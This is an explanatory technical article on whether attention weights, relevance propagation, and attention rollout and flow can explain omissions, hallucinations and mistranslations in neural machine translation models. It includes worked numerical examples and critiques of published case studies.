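# Whether attention weights and attention flow explain errors in neural machine translation

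## How translation models use attention, and what counts as dropped content

Neural machine translation uses a single neural network trained on pairs of sentences that have the same meaning in two languages. Since the mid-2010s, most of these networks have used a mechanism called attention. Before writing each word of the translation, the network computes a set of weights over the words of the original sentence. These weights seem to show which words the network used, so they are an obvious place to look when a translation goes wrong, especially when part of the original is missing.

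Older statistical systems translated phrase by phrase and linked each output phrase to the source phrase it came from. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, describes these links (the word alignment) as an explanation of the translation. The survey calls it tempting to interpret attention the same way, but cites the warning in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) that attention and word alignment may "dramatically diverge". They can diverge because of how the models compute.

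### Translation one token at a time

Translation models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sentence in the original language is the source, its translation the target. One part of the model, the encoder, turns the source into vectors, that is, lists of numbers. Another part, the decoder, writes the target token by token. At every step it has the encoder's vectors and the target prefix (the tokens it has already written) to go on, and from these it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The probability of a complete target y for a source x is the product over the steps t:

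p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

The simplest way to produce a translation is to pick the most probable token at every step. Beam search, a more thorough method, keeps several partial translations and drops the weaker ones at each step (Li, 2022, *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*). A translation is complete when the decoder picks a special end-of-sentence token. A translation's probability is a product with a factor for every target token and none for any source token, so skipping a source word lowers that probability only indirectly, by making the tokens around the gap less probable.

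The first neural encoder-decoders squeezed the whole source into one vector of fixed length. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck and introduced attention to get round it. Their networks were recurrent: they go through a sentence token by token and update an internal state on the way. The new encoder keeps a vector hⱼ for every source position j. Before writing target token t, the decoder scores each of these vectors against its current state sₜ₋₁ with a small network a, turns the scores into weights, and takes the weighted sum:

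eₜⱼ = a(sₜ₋₁, hⱼ)

αₜⱼ = exp(eₜⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eₜₖ)

cₜ = Σⱼ αₜⱼ hⱼ

The α's are the attention weights. The softmax function in the second line makes them positive and makes them add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for a three-word source become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then uses the sum cₜ to calculate the next token. The small network is trained together with the rest of the model, without labels showing which source words correspond to which target words.

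On an English–French test set, the model with attention scored 26.75 BLEU (a measure of overlap with a human translation, out of 100), compared with 17.82 for the same kind of network without it. Its quality also held up on sentences of 50 words or more. The attention weights looked sensible too. When the model translated "the man" as "l'homme", it spread its weight over both English words as it wrote the article. Bahdanau and colleagues thought this was better than a strict word-to-word link because the French article depends on the noun that follows.

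Each attention weight applies to an encoder state hⱼ, which joins the states at position j of two recurrent networks, one reading left to right and the other right to left. hⱼ therefore holds information about the whole sentence, with an emphasis on the words near j. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* lists this among the complications of treating attention as alignment. For example, a large weight at the position of a verb may bring in a "not" from two words earlier, so a small weight at the position of "not" does not prove that the negation failed to reach the decoder.

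### The Transformer

In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built the Transformer from attention and simple feed-forward networks, without recurrence. Most of the experiments on attention and translation errors study models of this design. The original encoder and decoder are each a stack of six layers. Each layer takes in one vector of 512 numbers per token and outputs a revised one.

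Attention in the Transformer works with three vectors, all of them learned projections of the token representations. The position that gathers information supplies a query. Each position that offers information supplies a key, which the model compares with the query, and a value, which is the content it passes on. If the rows of the matrices Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the length of a key, then

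Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The softmax produces the attention weights, and multiplying them by V gives the weighted sum of the value vectors. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls.

The model uses this operation in three places. Self-attention in the encoder lets every source token gather information from every other. Self-attention in the decoder does the same for the target prefix, with a mask that hides later positions. Cross-attention connects the two, taking its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder's output. It succeeded the 2014 mechanism and is usually what people mean when they talk about what a translation model "attends to". Every attention layer has eight heads that run in parallel, each with its own projections down to 64 numbers. For a single target token, the original Transformer thus computes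 48 sets of cross-attention weights (six layers times eight heads). When researchers plot attention, they usually plot the average over the heads of one layer, or raw attention for short.

Each of these operations has a residual connection, in which the layer adds the operation's result to its input vector and then normalises the sum. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, explain that in cross-attention the input vector represents the target prefix and the added result comes from the source. The source's influence at that step therefore depends on the relative size of the two. Attention weights don't measure this influence, because they sum to one however much the source contributes. They also leave out the size of the value vectors, so a weight of 0.9 on a vector close to zero contributes very little.

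A single layer's attention weights are at best a partial account of what happens in that layer, and the model has many layers. Attention rollout and attention flow trace the weights through all the layers. Relevance propagation instead passes a prediction's score backwards through the network, without treating the weights as an explanation.

Another difficulty is that the model computes its attention weights before it chooses a token, as Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) observe in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*. Two candidate translations might share a prefix, after which one continues with the translation of the subject and the other with that of an adverb. The weights at that step are identical for both, although the two tokens correspond to different source words.

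### Omission, hallucination, mistranslation

In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) had professional translators mark errors in the output of one multilingual model across 18 translation directions. The guidelines they gave the translators provide workable definitions of these errors.

An omission is source content that has no counterpart in the translation. In one English–Spanish example, the source sentence is "Most televisions are made in a way to please the general public", and the Spanish translation has nothing for "in a way".

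A hallucination is content in a translation that is unrelated to the source. For example, the model translated "Bye" as "Hasta luego, amigo", adding "amigo" ("friend"), which has no counterpart in the English. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) notes that usage of the term varies. Some studies use it only for output that is entirely unrelated to the source.

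A mistranslation renders source content wrongly. Bahdanau and colleagues give an example from the network without attention, which translated a sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The French has "en fonction de son état de santé" (according to his state of health). To distinguish mistranslations from hallucinations, Dale and colleagues had annotators consider whether the wrong word shares a category of meaning with some source word, has a semantic connection with it, or could reasonably be explained as coming from it. An error is a hallucination only if it meets none of these criteria. The error about the doctor's health clearly meets at least one, so it counts as a mistranslation.

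Dale and colleagues grade an error's severity by the number of words involved. An error of one or two words is word-level, one of three or more is partial, and one that affects nearly all the words is full. They acknowledge that word count is a poor guide to the damage. For example, dropping "in a way" ranks as more severe than dropping "not", even though it is harmless.

Many papers call omission "under-translation", but Vamvas and Sennrich (2022) point out in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary* that MQM, a standard scheme for classifying translation errors, uses that word only for translations that are not specific enough. They also cite human annotation of English–German and Chinese–English output in which omissions were more common than additions.

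Omissions are difficult for explanation methods. Ding and colleagues formally define the usual problem as finding the source word that contributed most to the model's prediction of a target token yₜ, but an omitted word has no yₜ. Ferrando and Costa-jussà analyze a German sentence that opens "Herr Kommissar, liebe Kolleginnen und Kollegen", which their model translated as "Mr, ladies and gentlemen". One can ask which source words led to "Mr" or to the comma after it, but the omission of "Commissioner" can't be explained this way because the output has no token for it.

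One way around this is to add up the attention weight each source word received over all the steps. Another is to examine why "Commissioner" had a low probability at the step where it should have appeared, but that requires already knowing what is missing and where it belonged.

### Saliency and erasure

A translation model produces attention weights as it translates. Other explanation methods probe the model from outside. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) sort these methods by whether they take derivatives or alter the input. They add that different methods can explain the same prediction differently.

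Gradient saliency measures how much a small change in an input changes the output. For a translation model, the score is computed from the derivative of a target token's probability with respect to a source token's vector. Each score is specific to the chosen target token, so it avoids the timing problem of attention. However, it only reflects the effect of small changes. If the predicted probability is so high that small changes barely affect it, the derivative is close to zero even for a word the prediction depends on. Ding and colleagues therefore average the score over many copies of the input with random noise added. For a German–English Transformer, this reduced disagreement with human-drawn word links from 77.7 to 36.4 percent, compared with 53.4 percent for the model's attention weights.

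Erasure means removing an input and recording how the output changes. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied it to models that judge whether a film review is favourable. They defined a word's importance as the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when the word is removed. Importance can be negative, which indicates that the word had counted against the correct label. One model, for example, was better at recognising "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" as praise when "bonehead" was removed.

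Vamvas and Sennrich turned this negative case into a test for omissions that needs no written token. They delete a phrase from the source and recompute the average log-probability of the unchanged translation. If a German translation omits "after landing", it should be more probable given the English sentence without that phrase than given the full sentence. Human raters confirmed an omission in 36.3 percent of the flagged phrases for English–German and 13.8 percent for Chinese–English. One problem with erasure is that the shortened sentence may be ungrammatical, and the method assumes that the model's probabilities are still meaningful for such a sentence.

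### Faithful, plausible, and three separate questions

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. People cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. For the same reason, human labels of the "right" answer test only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also think it unproductive to treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no question, because any simplification of a large network will fail somewhere. They would rather measure how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

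They illustrate the gap with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with it because they would soon learn when to distrust the model, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with the model's reasoning. For translation errors, such a system would be excellent at *detection*, telling faulty output from sound, but useless for *location*, finding where in the model the fault arose.

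The test by Vamvas and Sennrich has the same limit for a more ordinary reason. They scored translations from many systems with a single model, mBART50, that had produced none of them. The test can detect that "after landing" is missing, but not why the original system dropped it. Finding the cause requires examining the model that made the error, and preferably changing the suspected part to see whether the error goes away. Repairing an error is separate from diagnosing it. A change in attention that restores lost words is useful whether or not the diagnosis behind it is correct, and a correct diagnosis may not suggest a remedy.

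### Three measures

Spearman correlation compares two rankings of the same items and ranges from 1, when they are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. AUC, the usual measure for detection, is the probability that a detector ranks a random faulty item above a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. Alignment error rate (AER) measures how much the word links extracted from a model differ from links drawn by people, so lower is better.

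Och and Ney (2003), in *Comparison of Statistical Alignment Models*, give the exact definition of the last of these. Their annotators marked unambiguous links as sure (S) and debatable ones as possible (P, which includes the sure ones). For a set A of proposed links,

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

If people marked ten sure links, and a model outputs ten links of which seven are sure and one more is possible, the alignment error rate is 1 − (7 + 8)/(10 + 10), or 25 percent. In Li's German–English comparison, attention from the best layer of a Transformer has an error rate of 32.6 percent, compared with 18.7 percent for GIZA++, a statistical tool from 2003.

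Such figures should be treated with care as evidence about explanations. AER tests plausibility, because the human links record which words correspond in meaning. The usual procedure also feeds the model a human translation token by token, regardless of what the model would have written, because the links exist only for that translation. The test therefore includes the words the model would have dropped on its own.

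## Early case studies: mistranslated sentences under attention and relevance propagation

Alignment error rates are averaged over a whole test set, usually of human translations. A more direct way to study errors is to take a sentence that a model translated badly and examine the model at the step where it went wrong. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017) did this for Chinese–English translation in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation* (a different Ding from the 2019 saliency study). They considered attention too limited because it only connects source words with target words and leaves out the influence of the target prefix, so they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a 2015 method for finding the pixels behind an image classifier's decision.

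Their model uses the recurrent design of Bahdanau and colleagues. They trained it on 1.25 million sentence pairs, with about 28 million Chinese words and 35 million English words. It scored 32.73 BLEU on the set they used to select the model. The examples are the model's own translations of a separate test set, so they include cases where it dropped words.

Each picture covers one step of a translation. It shows the attention weights and, below them, the relevance of every source word and every earlier target word at three successive stages: the context vector (the attention-weighted sum of encoder states), the decoder's hidden state, and the vector for the target word itself.

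### How relevance propagation divides a value

LRP starts from the value of one neuron and divides it among the neurons that feed into it. If neuron v adds up its inputs u, each multiplied by a weight w, then the share of one input is

share of u in v = wᵤᵥ u / Σᵤ′ wᵤ′ᵥ u′

Suppose a neuron receives 3 from one input and 1 from another. The total is 4, so the first input gets 75 percent of the neuron's relevance and the second gets 25 percent. The method then divides each input's relevance among its own inputs in the same way, and so on back to the words. A neuron that feeds several others collects relevance from all of them. The relevance of all the words adds up to the value of the starting neuron.

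A word's score in the pictures is a sum over all the numbers in its vector and all the neurons in the stage being examined, so a word that raises some neurons and lowers others can score close to zero despite having a large effect. Unlike attention weights, the scores don't add up to one.

The division becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 3 and −2.9 add up to 0.1, so the shares are 30 and −29. If the neuron's relevance is 2, its inputs get 60 and −58. If the second contribution were −3.1, the total would be −0.1 and the shares −30 and 31, so a small change in one contribution reverses the sign of both shares.

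These huge shares would be harmless in a purely linear network, because a neuron with a tiny value would also have a tiny relevance. But the recurrent units in this model contain gates, which are nonlinear neurons with values between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state the network keeps. A gate whose inputs add up to 0.1 has a value of about 0.52, so it can have substantial relevance to pass on even when its inputs almost cancel.

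The usual remedy is to add a small constant, the stabiliser, to the denominator. With a stabiliser of 0.2, the shares in the example shrink from 30 and −29 to 10 and about −9.7. They now add up to only a third, so two thirds of the relevance disappears. Ding and colleagues' formulas have no stabiliser.

Gates cause another difficulty because the network multiplies by them, and the basic rule only covers addition. For a product of two numbers, Ding and colleagues give each factor a share of the credit equal to its value divided by the sum of the two. If a gate of 0.9 multiplies a signal of 0.1, the gate gets 90 percent of the credit. It isn't clear why credit for a product should depend on the sum of its factors.

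Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, noted that Ding and colleagues had validated their method "only visually", and tested the 2017 product rule on LSTMs, another kind of recurrent network with gates. They first trained tiny networks to add two numbers placed in a longer sequence. The correct explanation is known for this task, since each number's relevance should rise and fall with its value. Under the product rule, the correlation between relevance and value was 0.01 for the first number and 0.10 for the second. Under a competing rule, which assigns all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, both correlations were above 0.999. The two numbers received 18 percent of the relevance under the product rule and almost 100 percent under the competing rule.

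They also removed the most relevant words from film reviews and measured how much a classifier's accuracy fell. The 2017 rule scored 15 and the competing rule 97, on a scale where random removal scores 0 and removal in the order found by erasure scores 100. A companion chapter, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019), describes the 2017 rule as "almost equivalent to random" at finding influential words. The 2017 rule also needed a stabiliser of 0.2 to give stable numbers, while 0.001 was enough for the other rules.

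Arras had proposed the winning rule herself, but its margin on the addition task is too large for that to matter much. A more serious limitation is that the tested networks add numbers or classify reviews. The translation model also multiplies by gates at every word it reads or writes, so there is good reason to doubt its exact relevance scores, though the results don't prove that the pictures of translation errors are wrong. Newer work has kept Arras's rule. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes its use in attention layers, where the attention weight counts as the gate and the value vector as the signal, so all the relevance passes to the value vector and none to the weight.

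### Two dropped words: "zhong" and "bu"

One of the test sentences reports that the Pakistani president "wins votes of confidence in senate and house". The Chinese for the two chambers is "can zhong liang yuan", literally "senate, house, two chambers". The model wrote "pakistani president win over democratic vote of confidence in the senate", which has nothing for "zhong", the house. (The president's name, Musharraf, is missing too, but Ding and colleagues don't discuss this.)

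An omitted word has no target token to explain, so they examined the end-of-sentence token, which the model generated after "senate" when it should have continued with "and house". At that step, "zhong" is important according to attention, while the relevance scores for the context vector give more importance to the end-of-sentence token of the Chinese sentence. At the last stage, that token and the target word "senate" are the most relevant.

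Attention and relevance can differ like this because the encoder's vector at "zhong" also carries information from the rest of the sentence. The attention weight on "zhong" covers all of that information, while relevance propagation is meant to divide it among the words it came from.

The attention weights could not have explained the omission, because they would have been the same if the model had gone on to write "and house".

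The relevance scores are specific to the chosen token, which here is the end-of-sentence token. The last target word and the source's end-of-sentence token presumably matter whenever a translation ends, even when it is complete. Explaining the omission would require knowing why the model assigned a higher probability to stopping than to "and", and the picture doesn't compare these two options.

The dropped negation is a more damaging error because it reverses the meaning. The Chinese clause "jiu tan bu shang fazhan", negated by "bu", means that there will be no development to speak of. The model produced "if we do not solve the problem of living, we will talk about development". The full Chinese sentence contains "bu" three times. The model translated the first as "do not" and the last as "still less", so it had no general difficulty with the word.

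Ding and colleagues looked at the step where the model wrote "about". Both attention and relevance rank "bu" as the most relevant word at that step, but the model omitted it from the translation. Searching for source words with little attention would probably have missed this omission.

They suggest, as "one possible reason", that the target words "will talk" may have had the most influence on the next word. This is plausible, since "about" is a natural way to continue "we will talk" whatever the source contains. But it is hard to reconcile with relevance scores that rank "bu" first, unless that ranking covers only source words.

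The choice of step is also a problem, because the paper analyses only "about", and the model had already made the error by then. English would normally put the negation before "talk", as in "we cannot talk about development". Even if the prefix "will talk" made "about" almost inevitable, that doesn't explain why the model wrote "will talk". The steps at which it chose "will" and "talk" would be more informative. The paper's summary still lists the critical role of the target prefix as a finding and cites this example in support.

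### Repeated and invented words

Another source sentence says that Americans have a tradition of honesty and of admitting mistakes. The translation begins "in the history of the history of the history of the americans", and "history" appears a fourth time near the end. For the second "history", the most relevant words are the Chinese for "Americans" and "history" and the target word "the" just before it. Ding and colleagues conclude that the repetition comes from both the target prefix and misplaced attention. Their picture shows a contribution from the prefix, but it comes mainly from "the", which could precede almost any English noun, so it doesn't explain why the model repeated "history".

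In the next case, the model should have said that a key topic of a meeting was transatlantic relations. It wrote "a key topic of the meeting is to forge ahead", which is both a hallucination and an omission by the definitions of Dale and colleagues. When the model wrote "forge", its attention was highest on "kuadaxiyang" (transatlantic), which it left out of the translation. The same happened with "zhong" and "bu", so in three of the five cases attention was highest on the omitted word. These examples refute the idea that, as a general rule, a model drops a word because it never attends to it.

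The relevance scores for "forge" are spread over several source and target words. Ding and colleagues say that unrelated words are more likely when many words have high relevance, but they give no counts. They also report that, for most target words, most of the context has high relevance to the decoder's hidden state, but their remark about "forge" concerns a later stage, the vector for the target word. Wide spread would be a warning sign at that stage only if it were wider for unrelated words than for correct ones, and they don't compare the two.

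In the last case, the translation of the sentence about the Pakistani president contains the word "democratic", which has no counterpart in the Chinese. Attention points to "xinren" (confidence), but the relevance scores give more importance to the end-of-sentence token and to the target words already written (the prefix), as we would expect if the model had generated the word from its prefix. Relevance propagation has its clearest advantage here, because cross-attention only covers the source and can't show the prefix at all. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) later extended LRP to the Transformer's attention layers and systematically measured the balance between source and prefix.

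### Chosen examples and an untested cause

All five errors come from four sentences, and Ding and colleagues don't explain how they chose them or how common each pattern is in the rest of the test set. This was normal at the time. The 2018 survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* lists their paper among several that display important words in selected examples, and says the evaluation of such pictures is "often limited to qualitative examples".

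In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Li, Liu and colleagues named the 2017 paper among the existing methods and complained that little progress had been made in measuring how good these methods were. They tested attention, two gradient methods and a form of erasure, but not relevance propagation. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also left it out of their 2026 comparison.

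The lack of a comparison with correct translations matters most for the claims about the prefix. Ding and colleagues include a few words that the model translated correctly, such as "visit" in a sentence beginning "my visit is to pray". There, too, the preceding target word, "my", has a very high relevance score. Since the prefix also contributes strongly to ordinary translations, a strong contribution next to an error doesn't show that the prefix caused it. Showing that would require comparing many faulty steps with similar correct ones, for example clauses where the model dropped "bu" with clauses where it kept it. Other researchers later studied dropped negation on a larger scale.

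A comparison would still only establish a correlation. The 2018 survey criticizes most analysis work of the period for this, but cites an exception, an experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues on whether a network gets the number of a verb right. They changed the network's hidden state partway through a sentence, and its predictions improved. The equivalent for "bu" would be to weaken the influence of the prefix just before the model outputs "will" and see whether "cannot" appears instead. Ding and colleagues did not try anything like this, and named models that control relevance directly as future work.

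Tu, Liu and colleagues (2016) had already run a similar experiment in *Context Gates for Neural Machine Translation*, though on whole translations rather than single steps. They used the same type of model and a training corpus of the same size, and multiplied either the source's or the prefix's input to the decoder by a factor such as 0.5. Weakening the source made translations shorter, and in a human evaluation of 200 sentences they were more fluent but conveyed less of the content. This supports the general idea that a model loses source content when its prefix has too much influence.

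When Tu and colleagues halved the prefix's contribution, most translations ran to the maximum length, three times that of the source. The model translated some source words repeatedly and left others untranslated, so weakening the prefix did not simply restore the lost content.

One of their examples also shows that a single sentence can be misleading. The unmodified model dropped "Guangdong" from a sentence about the province's exports in the first two months of the year. Halving the contribution of the source, which should have made the translation worse, restored "Guangdong" but lost the two months. Halving the contribution of the prefix made the model repeat "the export of" until it reached its length limit. It is therefore hard to predict, without running the experiment, whether a weaker prefix would have preserved the "bu" in the sentence about development.

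## Tracing attention through many layers: rollout and flow

The recurrent models in these case studies have one attention layer between the source and the target, whereas a Transformer has attention in every layer of its encoder and decoder. A weight in the fifth encoder layer applies to an output of the fourth, which is already a mixture of outputs from the third, and so on down to the words. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed two methods, attention rollout and attention flow, for converting upper-layer weights into weights on the input tokens. Both need only the attention weights.

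### Why upper-layer weights do not refer to words

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the mixing in BERT, a 12-layer encoder for English text, using derivatives to estimate how much each input token contributes to the vector at each position. A token's median share in the vector at its own position was 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent at layer six and 10.7 percent at the last layer. At the last layer, some other token was the largest contributor at 30 percent of positions. A strong link to "not" in a plot of BERT's top layer therefore leads to a vector in which "not" typically contributes only about a tenth of the content.

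Even after this mixing, Brunner and colleagues could identify the right token from its last-layer vector 93 percent of the time, using a simple learned mapping. The shares also depend on the model and how they are measured. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) applied a different measure to translation encoders and found that a token's share in the final vector at its own position was 41 percent in a six-layer German–English model and 47 percent in a 12-layer multilingual one. Even by this measure, more than half of what the decoder receives from a source position comes from other tokens.

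### The residual correction

Both methods have to account for the residual connection around each attention operation. Let V be the matrix of vectors entering a layer and W the layer's attention weights, averaged over heads. Abnar and Zuidema simplify the layer to

V_new = V + WV = (W + I)V

where I is the identity matrix, which links each position to itself. The rows of W + I add up to two, so they halve everything:

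A = 0.5W + 0.5I

For example, suppose the first of two positions has attention weights of 0.4 on itself and 0.6 on the other. Halving these weights gives 0.2 and 0.3. The residual connection then adds 0.5 to the position's weight on itself, so the corrected weights are 0.7 and 0.3.

This correction assumes that the residual connection and the attention contribute equally in every layer, but their actual contributions depend on the size of the vectors.

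### Rollout: weights as proportions

Rollout treats each corrected weight as the proportion of information that passes along one link. To find how much passes along a path of several links, it multiplies their weights. It then adds up all the paths between an upper position and an input token. Matrix multiplication does exactly this, so for layers 1 to L the rollout is

R = A_L · A_(L−1) · … · A₁

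Take an input of two tokens and two layers with these corrected weights:

A₁ = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.3, 0.7]]

A₂ = [[0.7, 0.3], [0.1, 0.9]]

Each row is for a position that gathers information, and each column is for a position that supplies it. Two paths connect the first upper position to the first token. The path through the first middle position has weight 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the path through the second has weight 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the first token's total weight is 0.51. The second token's total weight is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49.

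The upper layer's weights alone, 0.7 and 0.3, suggested a clear preference for the first token, but that preference almost disappears after tracing. Every row of A₁ and A₂ sums to one, so the two rollout results do too and can be read as shares.

These shares are sensitive to the residual correction. Without it, the raw attention weights are W₁ = [[0.2, 0.8], [0.6, 0.4]] and W₂ = [[0.4, 0.6], [0.2, 0.8]]. Multiplying these directly gives the first token 0.44 and the second 0.56, which reverses their order. With the same attention weights, if attention contributed a quarter of each layer's output and the residual connection three quarters, the shares would be about 0.70 and 0.30.

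### Flow: weights as capacities

Attention flow treats the corrected attention weights as pipe capacities. It computes the most that can flow between a position in an upper layer and one input token when no pipe exceeds its capacity and the amount entering each intermediate position equals the amount leaving it.

A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the path from the first upper position to the first token through the first middle position has capacities of 0.7 and 0.6, so it carries 0.6. The path through the second middle position has capacities of 0.3 and 0.3, so it carries 0.3, and the total flow is 0.9. For the second token, the paths carry 0.4 and 0.3, so the flow is 0.7. We can add these amounts because the paths share no pipe. In larger networks paths overlap, and calculating the flow requires a maximum-flow algorithm.

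The pipes at the upper position can carry only 1.0 in total, but the two values add up to 1.6 because the method computes each token's flow as if the other token needed no capacity. Each flow is therefore an upper limit. A flow of 0.9 means that up to 0.9 could have passed, while the token's actual share under rollout is 0.51. Rollout's division stays within all the capacities, so a token's flow can be far higher than its rollout share but never lower.

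A low flow does not rule out a large contribution. Attention weights don't limit how much information passes, because the size of the value vectors matters too.

*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how tokens compete for capacity. Suppose two tokens each have a connection with capacity 0.5 to the same middle position, which has a single connection with capacity 0.5 to the position above. Either token alone can send a flow of 0.5, but together they can send only 0.5 in total. This undermines an earlier argument by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky that flows are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a payoff fairly among players. Metzger and colleagues restore the result by defining the payoff as the sum of the separately computed flows, but they acknowledge that this definition makes the result trivial.

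Flow is also much slower. For d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give the running time as proportional to d·n² for rollout (correct for tracing a single upper position) and d²·n⁴ for flow. Doubling the sentence length makes rollout take four times as long and flow 16 times as long. Metzger and colleagues needed 1.4 to 2.1 seconds per predicted token on a personal computer, using the language model GPT-2 and a seven-word prompt.

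### The verb-number experiment

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a task where it is clear which word should matter. A model reads a sentence up to a missing verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. For "the key to the cabinets", it should use "key" and ignore "cabinets". They trained a six-layer encoder with eight heads per layer, which was right 96 percent of the time. The encoder predicts from the top-layer vector of a special classification token, so they traced attention from there.

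They compared the results with two other measures of importance. One was blank-out, a form of erasure that replaces one token at a time with a marker for unknown words and records how much the probability of the correct answer changes. The other was the gradient with respect to each input token. They used 2,000 test sentences. They also ran the gradient comparison on 100 sentences with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which they used to classify the sentiment of short texts. The figures are average Spearman correlations:

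| Method | Verb number, blank-out | Verb number, gradients | Sentiment, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, top layer | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout, top layer | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow, top layer | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Raw attention, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

At the top layer, rollout and flow both agree with blank-out far better than raw attention does. But the raw weights of the first layer do almost as well as rollout in all three comparisons. This makes sense, because in the first layer each position still stands for a single word. Flow has a noticeable advantage over the first-layer weights only on the verb-number gradients. Tracing does spare the user from picking a layer, which matters because the correlation between raw attention and blank-out was slightly negative in the third and fourth layers.

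In the first layer, rollout and flow have a correlation of only 0.32 with blank-out, compared with 0.69 for raw attention. At that layer, they differ from raw attention only by the residual correction, which halves all the weights and adds 0.5 to the classification token's own position. This can't change the order of the words, so the drop can only come from the classification token moving up the ranking. The token's advantage shrinks with each layer, to 0.5⁶ or about 0.016 after six. Some of rollout's improvement from 0.32 to 0.71 may therefore come only from this shrinking advantage.

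The sentiment results are poor for all methods. A correlation of 0.14 means the ranking by flow is almost unrelated to the ranking by gradients, and the spread between sentences (a standard deviation of about 0.2) is larger than any of the averages. The verb-number model is small and does one narrow task, so there is little reason to expect its correlation of 0.7 to hold for a translation model.

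Abnar and Zuidema also use rollout and flow to explain an error. In "here the NNS differ in that the female", where NNS stands for some plural noun, the model chose the wrong number for the missing verb. Both methods assign high scores to NNS, which isn't the verb's subject, and the researchers suggest that this can explain the mistake. But in a sentence about an "article" on large "systems", both methods also score the distracting plural highly, and the model was right. A high score on the wrong noun therefore doesn't distinguish the error from the correct prediction. The researchers' replacement test gives better evidence, because making the plural noun singular in the first sentence, or "article" plural in the second, flipped the model's answer.

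### Missing comparisons

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) objected in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that this evaluation had no benchmark independent of the model under study and made no comparison except with raw attention. But a test of faithfulness has to use the model itself, so independence from the model is no advantage.

 

The lack of competing methods is the more serious gap, and Chefer and colleagues partly filled it with a test on image classifiers. They hid parts of each image in the order a method ranked them, most relevant first, and averaged the classifier's accuracy as more of the image was hidden. A good ranking makes accuracy fall quickly, so lower scores are better. Raw attention scored 24.0, rollout 20.1, a partial form of relevance propagation 19.6, and their own method, which combines relevance propagation with gradients, 17.0. Rollout improved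 on raw attention here too, but both methods that use relevance propagation did better. They left out flow because it was too slow.

They also point out that rollout gives the same result for every possible output, because it uses only the attention weights. For translation, this is the timing problem again, and flow has it too. Neither method can represent a word that counts against an output, since attention weights are never negative.

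### Masked decoders

Abnar and Zuidema tested only encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. They warned that in a decoder, where a mask hides later positions, rollout and flow would both favour tokens near the beginning. They advised users to correct first for the number of positions each token can attend to.

A small calculation shows how strong this bias can be. Suppose a decoder has three tokens, and each position spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. After the residual correction, the third position has weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Over six such layers, rollout from the third position gives the first token 73 percent of the weight, the second 18 percent and the third 9 percent, even though attention was spread evenly in every layer. The first token accumulates weight because its position can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches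 it stays there.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the same tendency mathematically in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* and find that it grows with depth. Metzger and colleagues correct for position so that a decoder with equal attention weights everywhere gives every token the same flow. Even with this correction, the first token received the most flow in GPT-2 and in a dialogue model, whatever the input.

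In a translation model, the bias affects the target prefix but not the source, because the encoder has no mask. The bias matters for any claim that a translation went wrong because the model relied too heavily on the beginning of its own output.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested how much of the problem comes from the fixed one-half in the residual correction. They used gradients to measure each position's influence on the next token in ten language models and three text collections, averaging over many texts. They then computed how far rollout's predicted influence would have to shift to match the measurements, as a fraction of the text's length. The average distance was 0.62 for rollout without residual connections and 0.60 with the one-half correction, so the correction hardly helped. When they replaced the one-half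 with a balance estimated in each layer from the sizes of the vectors that the layer adds together, the distance fell to 0.09.

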